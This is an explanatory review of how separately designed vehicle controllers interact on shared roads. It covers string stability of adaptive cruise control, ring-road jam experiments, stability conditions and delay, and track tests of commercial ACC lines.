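# How independently designed AI controllers fail together on shared infrastructure: evidence from connected vehicles and learned traffic control

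## How automated controllers come to affect one another on a road

Programs now make many of the small decisions that move road traffic. Cruise control holds a car at a distance from the car in front, timers at junctions share out the green light, and navigation services pick the streets that drivers take. Engineers call these programs controllers. Each one repeatedly measures its surroundings and acts on them. Carmakers, city traffic departments and software companies build their own controllers and mostly check that their own products work. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) noted in *Flow*, a paper on training automated vehicles in simulated traffic, that developers of driver assistance, for example, concentrated on the single vehicle and paid less attention to its effects on the rest of the transport system. But on a shared road, each controller's surroundings include the other controllers,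 so several that work well alone can oscillate, jam or block one another when they run together.

### One car's braking is the next car's measurement

A controller repeatedly measures, decides and acts. For example, *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving test car on a circular track. A sensor measures the gap to the car ahead 30 times a second, and the on-board program uses changes in the gap to calculate that car's speed. With plenty of room, the program selects the speed that the engineers asked for, and with almost no room it selects zero. In between, it blends these two speeds with the speed of the car ahead. When the test car is closing in on the car ahead, the thresholds for "plenty" and "almost no" room both increase by the distance it would need to shed the difference in speed at a comfortable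 rate, so it starts braking earlier. A second program turns the selected speed into pressure on the accelerator or the brake. This changes the gap, which the sensor then measures again.

Carmakers have sold adaptive cruise control (ACC) since the 1990s. ACC is a control loop that sets a car's speed using the measured distance to the car ahead and that car's speed. Most versions aim for a constant time gap, which is the time the car would take, at its current speed, to cover the distance to the car ahead. At 108 km/h, a gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres. The international standard for ACC allows gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) explains that a fixed time gap leaves the same margin for reacting at any speed, whereas studies in the 1990s found that controllers holding a fixed distance could not keep a line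 of cars stable.

Cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) exchange no messages, so each car responds only to what its sensor detects of the car directly ahead. When the first car brakes, the second detects a shrinking gap and brakes too, and the third then responds to the second. Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu (2014) describe the resulting delay in *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*. If sensing, computing and braking together take 1.5 seconds in each car, the first car's braking takes 4.5 seconds to reach the fourth. Sensing errors also accumulate from car to car. In a demonstration by their group at Berkeley, the first car slowed gently at 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity), and the deceleration grew to 0.3 g further back. Whether a disturbance grows or dies out along a line of cars depends on the controllers. A line has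 string stability if disturbances do not grow along it.

Radio communication can avoid this delay. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) is ACC that also uses data sent from outside the car, usually from other vehicles, so that a follower can respond to what the car ahead is about to do before the gap shrinks. In a road trial described by Shladover and colleagues, ordinary drivers were content with CACC gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds in dense traffic, compared with ACC settings of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. Here, "platoon" means any line of vehicles in which each follows the one ahead, as it does in Korbmacher and colleagues' work. Shladover and colleagues reserve the word for lines that hold a fixed distance under tight radio control.

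### Twenty-two drivers on a circle

Traffic can fail even when nothing is wrong with any one vehicle. The best-known demonstration involved no automation. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues published an experiment in which 22 people drove in a single lane round a flat circular track, 230 metres in circumference, with no junctions or obstacles. The cars began evenly spaced and moving at the same speed. According to the Institute of Physics announcement, *An accident?* (2008), the drivers were told to go steadily at 30 km/h, and for a while they did. Then small variations in speed added up as each driver braked a little in response to the car in front, until some cars briefly stopped. The cluster of stopped cars moved backwards round the ring as drivers left its front and others joined its rear. Stop-and-go waves like this one also halt motorway traffic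 for no visible reason.

*Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment*, a separate report by the same team (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues), gives more detail. The team filmed the track from its centre and recorded every car's position three times a second. No jam formed with 20 cars, but with 22 and with 23 a jam formed within minutes and travelled backwards at about 20 km/h, as jams on real motorways do. In the run with 23 cars, one slow driver happened to dissolve the wave, but another wave soon formed. In the run with 22 cars, traffic looked its best just before the jam, with all the cars moving fast and at nearly the same speed, so somebody watching only the average speed would not have seen the jam coming.

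The density at which a jam forms depends partly on how people drive. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) describes tests on a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium, using cars of a single model and student drivers who took turns. The team varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. On the second day, traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more, although between 28 and 30 cars both conditions occurred at the same density. On the first day, the swings in speed did not grow with density, even with as many as 40 cars on the ring. The drivers had been extremely cautious, and the team left that day's sessions, apart from the warm-ups, out of most of the analysis.

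Using one model of car rules out differences between vehicles as the cause of stop-and-go waves, but not differences between drivers. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, removed those differences by simulating 22 cars on a ring that all followed the same rule. Each car accelerated towards the speed that suited its gap and towards the speed of the car in front. Stop-and-go waves still appeared and persisted, so they can arise without a bad driver or any other difference between drivers.

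Any of Sugiyama's 22 drivers, alone on the track, could have kept up 30 km/h for as long as the fuel lasted. The jam was an emergent failure, meaning a failure that no single unit shows when tested alone. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formal version. Let $\pi_i$ stand for the policy of controller $i$, the rule by which it turns observations into actions, and let $\pi$ be the joint behaviour of all $N$ of them together. Let $F$ be a specification, a requirement that a given behaviour either meets or breaks. A property is emergent when

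$$F(\pi) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N)$$

The case that matters for safety is when each controller passes its own test but the group fails. The ring experiment is an example if the requirement is to keep moving.

Some philosophers call something emergent only if nobody could have predicted it from the parts, even in principle. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist Rushby asked whether such failures in complex systems are truly emergent or "just unexpected", and thought the latter more likely. Traffic fits his view well, because once engineers have measured how one car responds to the car ahead, they can often calculate whether a long line of such cars will amplify a disturbance. Cars that amplify disturbances in a line can still pass the single-car test because it checks only whether one car settles down behind a steady leader.

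### Spacing, timing and routes

Automated controllers affect one another most directly when one car follows another. They also do so through signal timing, speed limits and route choices.

Much of the equipment that controls traffic is fixed in place. Stern and colleagues list the main kinds on motorways as variable speed limits on overhead signs and ramp meters, which are traffic lights that let cars onto a motorway a few at a time. Junction signals do a similar job in towns. When one signal turns green, it releases a bunch of cars, which the detectors at the next junction measure a minute later. If the first signal is timed without taking the next junction into account, it can cause a queue there that is too long for the road. Controllers can also affect cars more directly. In one form of CACC, which Shladover and colleagues also describe, a traffic management centre sends recommended speeds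 to the cars by radio, and each car adopts the figure as its maximum. The output of a roadside controller then becomes an input to every equipped car in range. A car's own controller updates many times a second, while recommended motorway speeds change at most once every few seconds or minutes.

Route choice is slower still. A navigation service sends drivers to the road it estimates is quicker, and where they go changes the travel times. Traffic information is always a little out of date by the time anyone acts on it. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, studied the same arrangement in computer networks, where many independent programs choose among shared resources using delayed reports. Each choice is reasonable given the information available, but together the choices make the load swing back and forth. On roads, this happens when drivers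 all leave a busy street for a quiet one and congest it.

Events at one level also affect the others. For example, a stop-and-go wave on a motorway lengthens travel times, so a navigation service diverts drivers into town, where the signals are not timed for the extra traffic.

### Copies, designs tuned together, and strangers

In ordinary ACC, an engineer writes the deciding step of the loop as a formula. Many newer controllers learn it through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Altmann and colleagues trained small programs to move across a grid to a target by giving them minus 1 for every step and plus 50 for arriving. The trained controller is called a policy and is usually a neural network. In traffic, the reward can be something no single driver cares about, such as the average speed of all vehicles on the road. This is a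 large part of the method's appeal for Wu and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues studied what they named mixed autonomy, traffic in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. Earlier research had mostly studied either a single automated car among human drivers or a road on which every car is automated. Traffic between these extremes is harder to handle because the designer controls only some of the vehicles, sensors capture only part of the scene, and nobody has an exact model of human drivers. Wu and colleagues also apply the term to signals and road pricing when only some of them are automated.

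Mixed autonomy describes how many vehicles are automated, but not how many designs they use. Wu and colleagues remark that when every vehicle is automated, all the automated components are known and need no modelling. That holds if one organisation built them all, but with ten manufacturers on the road, each knows only its own design and has to guess at the others.

It therefore matters which controllers an experiment used. They may be copies of one design, different designs that one team trained or tuned together so that each could adapt to the others, or different designs from makers who did not coordinate, which first interact in use. Real roads have the third kind of mix, but most of the evidence comes from the first two.

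Researchers often study copies of a single controller because a laboratory seldom has any controller but its own, and manufacturers do not publish theirs. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to simulate traffic, which is to train a model of one driver, treating everyone else as part of the environment, and then copy it into many vehicles. Experiments on radio-linked cars had likewise covered only small groups with identical control systems when Segata, Ghiro and Lo Cigno wrote *On the Progressive Introduction of Heterogeneous CACC Capabilities*. Theoretical studies of varied groups had mostly varied the vehicles and kept a common control scheme.

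Segata and colleagues mixed two published CACC designs in simulation, and their set-up shows how easily an experiment with different designs can become one with designs tuned together. One design holds a fixed distance and uses radio data from the first car in the line. The other holds a time gap and uses data only from the car directly ahead. When a car of the second kind is in the middle of the line, the fixed-distance cars behind it can no longer rely on the first car's data. The researchers therefore added a rule that these cars treat the time-gap car as their new leader. The rule is sensible, but two competing manufacturers would have to agree on it beforehand.

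Some tests have combined separately designed controllers. Korbmacher and colleagues review track tests that lined up commercial ACC cars of several makes, including one with five cars from four manufacturers. Altmann and colleagues had to imitate this situation, so they trained programs that move around a grid separately and only then ran them together, which they compare to buying from different vendors. In one layout, two programs start at equal distances from a doorway, each with its target on the far side. Both take the shortest path and arrive at the same moment, and neither gets through before the run times out. Two driverless taxis meeting head-on in a narrow street would block each other in much the same way. In another layout, with coins to collect, one program can end up trailing the other and picking up nothing; this sort of failure occurred in 15 of 20 random arrangements. Yet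 both programs came from the same training method with the same reward, so they were not really different designs. The researchers also had access to both programs when they fixed the doorway problem by adding a waypoint that sends one of the two on a detour.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can fail in groups, includes an experiment that comes closer in one respect, because its two controllers had learned different things. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American practice, and another to pull over to the left, which they gave as the Indian convention. Paired on the same simulated road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while base models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose the clashing conventions on purpose,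 so the result is evidence of how badly a clash can go, not of how often separate makers would produce one. They expect many such failures to go away as AI systems get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate, which is often the case on a road.

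## Why a small change of speed grows along a line of cars

A cruise controller has local stability if its car returns to the target gap after a small disturbance while the car ahead holds a steady speed. A line of fixed length has platoon stability if every follower returns to its target gap once the leader holds a steady speed. String stability is stricter because it requires that disturbances not grow along a line of any length.

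Suppose the first car briefly slows by 1 m/s, the second by 1.1 m/s and the third by 1.2 m/s, and all three then return to their old speed. The line has local and platoon stability because every car recovers. But the slowdown grows from each car to the next, so the line lacks string stability. If the pattern continues, a car far enough back will have to stop.

Monteil, Bouroche and Leith (2016), in *L2 and L∞ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic*, showed that a car is locally stable, meaning that it returns to its steady state after a small disturbance, as long as it speeds up when its gap widens or the car ahead pulls away, and eases off when its own speed is too high. Any finite line of such cars also returns to its steady state, because each car responds only to the one in front. How large the swings become in the meantime depends on the controller's parameters.

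### The standard model of adaptive cruise control

Without access to carmakers' code, researchers use a formula that imitates the behaviour of the whole car. In the most common one, the acceleration $a$ of a car with ACC is

$$a = k_1\,(g - g_0 - T v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v)$$

Here $g$ is the gap from bumper to bumper, $g_0$ is the gap at standstill, $T$ is the time gap and $v$ is the car's own speed. The first bracket is the gap error, which is the actual gap minus the target gap. The second is the difference in speed between the car and the one ahead. The coefficients $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car responds to each.

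At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 10 metres, the target gap is 47.5 metres. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are both 0.2 (in metres and seconds), a gap 5 metres too short makes the car brake at 1 m/s². If the car ahead is also 1 m/s slower, the braking increases by 0.2 m/s².

A real controller's response can also depend on engine speed, engine temperature and the slope of the road, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) note in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*. They still use the simple formula to describe the car and controller as one system, because it reproduces recorded drives well and is easy to analyse.

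### The gain from one car to the next

Start with a line of identical cars, all at the same steady speed and at their target gaps. Let $u_n$ be the small deviation of car $n$ from the steady speed, and $y_n$ the deviation of its gap. The gap widens when the car ahead is faster, so $\dot y_n = u_{n-1} - u_n$, where the dot means the rate of change over time. The ACC formula becomes

$$\dot u_n = k_1\,(y_n - T u_n) + k_2\,(u_{n-1} - u_n)$$

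The standstill gap has dropped out, so it has no effect on string stability. Differentiating once more and substituting the expression for $\dot y_n$ gives an equation in speeds alone:

$$\ddot u_n + (k_1 T + k_2)\,\dot u_n + k_1 u_n = k_2\,\dot u_{n-1} + k_1 u_{n-1}$$

The Laplace transform, a standard tool for such equations, replaces each time derivative with multiplication by a variable $s$. The ratio of the follower's deviation to that of the car ahead is then

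$$\Gamma(s) = \frac{k_2 s + k_1}{s^2 + (k_1 T + k_2)\,s + k_1}$$

Any disturbance is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a linear formula like this one acts on each wave separately. At $s = i\omega$, where $\omega$ is the frequency in radians per second, $|\Gamma|$ is the gain, the factor by which a speed swing of that frequency grows or shrinks from one car to the next. After $n$ identical followers the factor is $|\Gamma|^n$. A gain of 1.05 is hardly noticeable in one car, but over fifty cars it multiplies a swing by more than eleven.

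String stability therefore requires $|\Gamma(i\omega)| \le 1$ at every frequency. Squaring both sides turns this into

$$k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2 \;\le\; (k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_1 T + k_2)^2\omega^2$$

Most of the terms cancel, and dividing what remains by $\omega^2$ leaves

$$\omega^2 + k_1\,(k_1 T^2 + 2 k_2 T - 2) \;\ge\; 0$$

Slow waves, with $\omega$ close to zero, are the hardest to satisfy. The inequality holds for all of them only if

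$$k_1 T^2 + 2 k_2 T \;\ge\; 2$$

Shang and Wang (2026) derive the same condition, with both sides halved, in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*.

The formula for $\Gamma$ also shows why the two-car check is a poor guide. Whether one car settles behind a steady leader depends only on the denominator, which describes a decaying motion whenever $k_1$, $k_2$ and $T$ are positive. The gain also depends on the numerator, which describes how the movements of the car ahead affect the follower.

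### Why keeping a constant distance always fails

A controller that holds a constant distance has $T = 0$. The left side of the condition is then zero for any $k_1$ and $k_2$, so it cannot reach 2, and every wave with $\omega^2$ below $2k_1$ grows.

Suppose each car tries to keep a fixed distance from the one ahead, and the first car slows from 25 to 20 m/s and stays there. The second car responds a little late, so it is briefly faster than the first and the gap shrinks. To restore the gap, it has to drive below 20 m/s for a while, so the third car faces a larger drop in speed than the second did. If the cars instead keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the target distance shrinks by 7.5 metres when the speed falls by 5 m/s. The second car can then slow down late, end up 7.5 metres closer, and be at its target distance without dropping below 20 m/s.

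A cleverer formula would not rescue the constant distance. Farnam and Sarlette (2018), in *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control*, recall a proof that covers every stable linear controller that acts only on the distance error to the car ahead. It rests on a theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode, which for such a controller gives

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|\Gamma(i\omega)|\,\frac{d\omega}{\omega^2} \;\ge\; 0$$

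The logarithm is negative at frequencies that the controller damps and positive at frequencies that it amplifies. Since the total cannot be negative, a controller that damps some frequencies must amplify others. A time gap adds the car's own speed to the calculation, so the theorem no longer applies.

That makes string stability possible but not guaranteed. *The Unscented Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Parameter Identification* (Ampountolas, 2023) explains that, in the standard model, the line is stable whatever the coefficients when the time gap is very long, and becomes unstable as the time gap approaches zero.

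### A line of identical cars, worked through

With $k_1 = 0.2$, $k_2 = 0.2$ and $T = 1.5$ seconds, the left side of the condition is $0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05$, well short of the required 2. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use these values, plus a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, as an example of an unstable line.

One such car on its own looks fine. Behind a steady leader, its gap error swings back and forth with a period of about 17 seconds, and within one period the swings shrink to less than 2 per cent of their original size. The trouble appears only when the leader's speed varies:

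| Period of the leader's speed swing | Gain per car | Size after 7 cars | Size after 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.21 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 10 s | 0.64 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 21 s | 1.12 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 60 s | 1.03 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Speed swings with a period shorter than about 14 seconds fade along the line, and all slower ones grow. The gain from each car to the next peaks at about 1.12, for a period of about 21 seconds. If the leader's speed varies by 1 m/s with that period, the seventh follower's varies by 2.2 m/s and the twentieth's by 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

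An unstable line can look stable near the front because quick changes die out first. Monteil and colleagues simulated an unstable line with the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for human driving, and made the first car brake at 1 m/s² for five seconds. The largest deviation in speed shrank from car to car near the front and started to grow only further back. A design could therefore pass a test with three or four cars but fail with twenty.

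A small ring of cars can be misleading in the same way. Monteil and colleagues give settings at which each car amplifies some swings by up to 6 per cent, yet three such cars on a ring settle down. Instability on a ring is more informative, because cars that are unstable there cannot be string stable on a straight road, as Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues explain.

There are two obvious ways to fix the example. One is to keep the coefficients and lengthen the time gap to about 2.3 seconds, where $0.2T^2 + 0.4T$ reaches 2. That is slightly longer than the longest setting in the international standard for ACC. The other is to keep the time gap at 1.5 seconds and raise $k_2$, the response to the speed difference, from 0.2 to about 0.52.

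Stronger coefficients shorten the time gap a line needs to keep a speed change from growing. With $k_1$ and $k_2$ both at 0.5, the boundary falls to about 1.24 seconds. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues used these coefficients to simulate nine followers at time gaps below and above that boundary. At 0.75 seconds, the cars overshot both when the leader braked and when it sped up again. At 3.2 seconds, each car changed speed more smoothly than the one ahead of it.

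### What delay adds

The car described so far measures and acts instantly, but real cars take time to sense, compute and brake. Shang and Wang use 0.5 seconds as a typical figure for these delays. The gap keeps changing during the delay, so the follower has to make a larger correction.

Ma, Pagilla and Darbha (2025), in *Parasitic actuation lag limits the minimum employable time headway*, analysed delay in the engine and brakes. Engineers rarely know its exact length, so the paper assumes only an upper limit, $\tau_0$. A line is string stable for every delay up to that limit if the coefficients meet the condition already derived and also satisfy

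$$k_1 T + k_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\tau_0}$$

The original condition means that the car must respond strongly enough. The new one means that it must not respond too strongly to information that is already old. Some choice of coefficients meets both only if

$$T > 2\tau_0$$

With a delay of half a second, the time gap has to exceed one second, however well the engineers tune the rest.

Ma and colleagues' equations show that a half-second delay raises the peak gain in the worked example from 1.12 to about 1.24, so a disturbance grows about 4.5 times over seven cars instead of 2.2 times. The repaired version, with $k_2$ at 0.52, tolerates this delay because $k_1T + k_2$ is 0.82 and the limit is 1, but it amplifies disturbances again when the delay is one second. A two-car check would reveal very little of this, because even with the original coefficients, a single car behind a steady leader still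 settles down until the delay reaches about 1.6 seconds.

Delay can also destabilize a design that is stable in theory. Many cruise controllers have two layers, a planner that selects a target speed and a lower layer that works the throttle and brakes. *Significance of Low-level Controller for String Stability under Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) proves that the planner in one factory-fitted system is string stable at sensible settings. The proof assumes that the car always travels at exactly the target speed, which no real car does. If a car with this planner amplifies disturbances, the lower layer is the likely cause.

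### Short gaps, comfort and stability pull against each other

Lengthening the time gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 90 km/h, with cars 5 metres long and standstill gaps of 10 metres, a lane carries about 1,700 cars an hour at a time gap of 1.5 seconds and about 1,240 at 2.3 seconds.

Raising $k_2$ keeps the gap short, but the car then copies more of the small speed changes ahead. In the worked example, a ripple with a period of 5 seconds reaches the follower at 21 per cent of its size when $k_2$ is 0.2, and at 40 per cent when $k_2$ is 0.52. A higher $k_2$ also turns errors in the measured speed difference into more throttle and braking, which passengers feel along with the copied speed changes.

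Korbmacher and colleagues conclude from their review that carmakers have put comfort and smooth driving first, which makes their systems slow to respond and lines of cars using them unstable. Track tests have confirmed this instability. Carmakers have an incentive to prioritize comfort because buyers feel a jerky ride every day, while the growing wave affects the traffic behind them.

Stability also competes with safety. In the extreme case, a car on plain cruise control holds its set speed and ignores the car ahead, so it passes no disturbance back. In a simulation by Shang and Wang, the first follower in a line of such cars hit the leader after 41 seconds.

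Shang and Wang tried to get some of the benefit without the crash by simulating cars that shift gradually from ACC towards plain cruise control as the gap widens. When the shift began at shorter gaps than they assumed for cars on sale, throughput rose by up to 58.6 per cent and the variation in speed fell by up to 39.7 per cent. Part of that gain comes from a smaller margin for error. Their rule for a safe gap assumes that both cars brake equally hard, and it allows a gap of 14.5 metres in steady traffic at 90 km/h.

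Another idea is to let the time gap vary with conditions. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) describes a controller whose gain never exceeds 1, while the base time gap stays at the minimum or the driver's chosen value. Designers can then handle the driver's preference and the stability of the line separately, whereas in the standard model both depend on $T$.

### Stricter tests, and disturbances that are not small

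If the gain is at most 1, the energy of a disturbance (the squared deviation in speed, added up over time) does not grow from one car to the next. The peak deviation can still grow if a follower's speed deviates further than that of the car ahead but for less time. Monteil and colleagues consider the peak more important in practice because it determines whether cars collide.

Overdamped string stability prevents this by requiring each follower to reach the new speed without overshooting it. For the standard model, the extra requirement that Korbmacher and colleagues give reduces to $k_2 T \ge 1$. Any line that meets it also meets the ordinary condition, since $2k_2T$ alone is then at least 2. In the repaired example, with $k_2$ at 0.52 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, $k_2T$ is only 0.78. Its cars still dip slightly below the leader's new speed after braking, and for some disturbances the peak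 can still grow. Meeting the requirement would take a $k_2$ of about 0.67 at the same time gap, or a time gap of 5 seconds at the original $k_2$ of 0.2.

Definitions also differ in which cars they compare. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) separates a strong form, in which no car amplifies the movements of the one directly ahead, from a weak or "eventual" form, which compares the leader with cars further back. The two are equivalent in a line of identical cars, because $|\Gamma|^n \le 1$ only when $|\Gamma| \le 1$. When the cars differ, a line can satisfy the weak form without satisfying the strong one, because one car can damp what another has amplified.

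Some disturbances in traffic, such as gusts and slopes, affect every car at once instead of starting with the leader. Farnam and Sarlette proved that a suitable time-gap controller can keep each car's spacing error within a fixed limit under such conditions, however long the line is. But no controller of the kind they studied can also limit the sum of the squared errors over all the cars. Followers can avoid amplifying the leader's slow changes of speed, but they cannot damp them quickly enough along the line. In the standard model, this is because the gain at zero frequency must be exactly 1 for a lasting change in the leader's speed to reach every car eventually.

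All these calculations assume small disturbances. *Theoretical conditions for restricting secondary jams in jam-absorption driving scenarios* (2019) acknowledges that researchers rely on such calculations largely because large disturbances are much harder to analyze mathematically. The standard ACC formula is linear, but a real car has limited braking and cannot go slower than zero, and many models of driving respond differently at different speeds. Helbing and Moussaid (2008), in *Analytical Calculation of Critical Perturbation Amplitudes and Critical Densities*, studied a simple traffic model in which some densities are metastable, meaning that small disturbances fade but any disturbance above a critical size causes a lasting breakdown. They derived formulas for that critical size, which earlier researchers could find only by simulation.

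Monteil and colleagues produced a similar breakdown with settings of the Intelligent Driver Model that pass the linear test. They made the first car brake for five seconds and varied how hard it braked. When it braked at 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop, the disturbance grew along the line until cars stopped. They attribute this to the model's stability condition, which depends on speed. The settings were stable at the cars' original speed, but the braking slowed the line to speeds at which the same settings amplify disturbances.

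## What tests of commercial cruise control found

Simulations once suggested that adaptive cruise control (ACC) would remove most motorway congestion. Treiber and Helbing reported in 2001 that equipping 20 per cent of vehicles could eliminate congestion almost completely, and Davis found in 2004 that the same share could suppress traffic jams. Korbmacher and colleagues, who review this work, also describe an early European estimate that traffic flow would improve by 13 per cent if 40 per cent of vehicles used ACC with a time gap of one second. Bose and Ioannou found that simulated traffic was smoother with ACC in only 10 per cent of vehicles.

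All these studies used simple formulas to represent how an ACC car behaves. Treiber and Helbing chose the Intelligent Driver Model, as did Davis, who used a different formula for the human drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model damps disturbances at suitable settings, and Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* that Davis's jams disappeared because ACC made the traffic string stable. Bose and Ioannou's ACC cars were string stable among themselves but struggled among human drivers. Korbmacher and colleagues point out that real systems must also cope with delays, hills, bends and wind, and that a model including these needs a new stability analysis. The simulations showed what a well-designed controller could do, but they gave no evidence about how the controllers on sale behaved.

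Early tests of real cars were less encouraging. A 2003 study of three cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) predicted that they would overshoot substantially whenever the car ahead changed speed. In 2014 Milanés and Shladover found that a production ACC system on four cars amplified even mild speed changes. Gunter and colleagues later found that the ACC on a 2015 electric luxury car was unstable at both its shortest and longest following settings, although short lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances.

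### Seven models from two makers

In a larger study, Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two makers, all widely available in the United States, over more than 1,200 miles. Each test car used adaptive cruise control to follow a saloon car on ordinary cruise control. The lead car switched between 55 and 49 mph, then between 55 and 45. It also sped up and slowed down in steps between 35 and 75 mph, and suddenly slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds at a time. GPS receivers recorded both cars.

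The team then fitted the standard ACC formula, with a delay added, to each car at its shortest and longest following settings. They used a small part of the data to search by computer for the coefficients, time gap, delay and standstill gap that best reproduced the recorded speeds, and left the rest for checking the result. Most of the fitted models predicted speeds well and gaps less well. The worst fit was for a hybrid that braked strongly but accelerated weakly, which a formula with equal responses in both directions cannot reproduce. In the tests with sudden dips in speed, the model's predicted gap for this car was off by about 9.5 metres, or 14 per cent.

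All 14 fitted models were string unstable, and none was close to the boundary. Without delays, string stability requires $k_1T^2 + 2k_2T$ to be at least 2, but in the fitted models it ranges from 0.30 to 0.90. Adding the delays makes the instability worse.

The fitted values also show why the longest following setting did not help much. In all seven models, $k_2$, the response to the difference in speed, was weaker at the longest setting than at the shortest. In the full-size saloon, for example, the time gap rose from 0.82 to 2.05 seconds, but $k_2$ fell from 0.34 to 0.17, so the sum rose only from 0.59 to 0.74. With the stronger coefficients of the shortest setting, it would have reached about 1.6.

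### How 6 mph became 25

A fitted formula can be wrong, so the team also tested a real line of cars. Seven of the full-size saloons, all the same model and year, followed an automated lead car at 50 mph with their ACC on its shortest following distance. The lead car quickly slowed to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, until the seventh dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC can operate, so the system switched off and the driver took over.

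The last car's recorded speed fell from 50 mph to just under 25, a drop of about 25 mph. The paper's abstract gives the 25 mph figure, but Korbmacher and colleagues write that the disturbance grew to 19 mph. In fact it grew by 19 mph, from the original 6 mph to 25, and Gunter and colleagues use the number that way in their conclusion. The last car might have slowed further if the ACC had stayed on.

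The slowdown grew roughly fourfold over seven cars, or about 23 per cent per car. The fitted model predicted less growth, with the last car slowing only to about 33 mph. Gunter and colleagues concluded that their models may understate the instability of the real cars.

### Lines of different makes

The seven saloons all had the same design, unlike the mix of cars in ordinary traffic. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to that mix in four test campaigns in 2018 and 2019, using ordinary production models whose makers had not tuned them to work together.

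Researchers tested a line of five ACC cars from four manufacturers at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden. The line was string unstable in every condition they tried. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, the cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead. The same researchers had earlier measured response times similar to those of human drivers.

For the largest of the four campaigns, Ciuffo and colleagues rented ten cars from seven brands and tested them in several orders at 30 to 60 km/h at the ZalaZONE proving ground in Hungary. To measure response time, they compared each car's acceleration with the speed difference to the car ahead, and shifted one record in time until the two matched best. Response times were typically 1 to 1.5 seconds.

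On a nearly flat circular platform, a robotic lead car braked and then sped up again. The outcome depended strongly on the gap setting:

| ACC gap setting | Slowdown at the last car, compared with the first follower | Flow lost after a slowdown from 40 to 20 km/h | Extra energy used by followers, compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | More than double | 407 vehicles an hour | 19 to 37% |
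| Medium | About the same | 106 vehicles an hour | Too few data |
| Long | About half | 4 vehicles an hour | −4 to 9% |

The lost flow is how many fewer vehicles pass per hour while the line speeds up again than while it slows. The flow drops because cars leave larger gaps as they accelerate. The energy figures cover the work needed to move the cars, whatever engine they have.

The second track had hills and bends, and the lead car used cruise control to hold its speed. In one run at 30 km/h with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h when the road changed from downhill to uphill, though no driver had braked to start the slowdown. Long gaps reduced how much the slowdown grew from car to car on this track but did not prevent the growth.

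Nobody crashed at ZalaZONE, but several times a driver took over or an automatic emergency brake activated. Cars near the back of short-gap lines were sometimes less than 1.5 seconds from hitting the car ahead, assuming both kept their current speeds. The researchers, who were in the cars, were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided a crash if the leader had braked harder.

Some designs handled disturbances better than others. The Toyota RAV4 seemed to damp them on both tracks, while a Mercedes and a Mazda seemed to account for their growth in the long-gap lines on the hilly track. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that each car's place in the line may have affected these results. Still, the comparison suggests a stable commercial ACC may be possible without radio links.

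In a 2019 study, Knoop and colleagues had already driven a line of seven cars from four makes for almost 500 km on public roads. The cars had Level 2 automation, which controls speed and steering under a driver's supervision. Other drivers kept cutting in, even when the cars used their smallest following gaps. Korbmacher and colleagues report that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to continue safely. The worst moments came when the leader braked, sped up and braked again, which created a risk of rear-end collisions.

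These road and track tests are direct evidence that separately designed controllers can amplify a disturbance together. They do not show that mixing designs causes the problem, because the seven identical saloons also amplified disturbances.

### Are the machines worse than people?

Human drivers also create stop-and-go waves, so an unstable ACC could still be an improvement. Gunter and colleagues did not compare ACC with human drivers and left open the possibility that ACC does better. Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* describes closed-course tests by Ford and Vanderbilt University that compared drivers with and without ACC. The researchers concluded that ACC could reduce jams that have no obvious cause.

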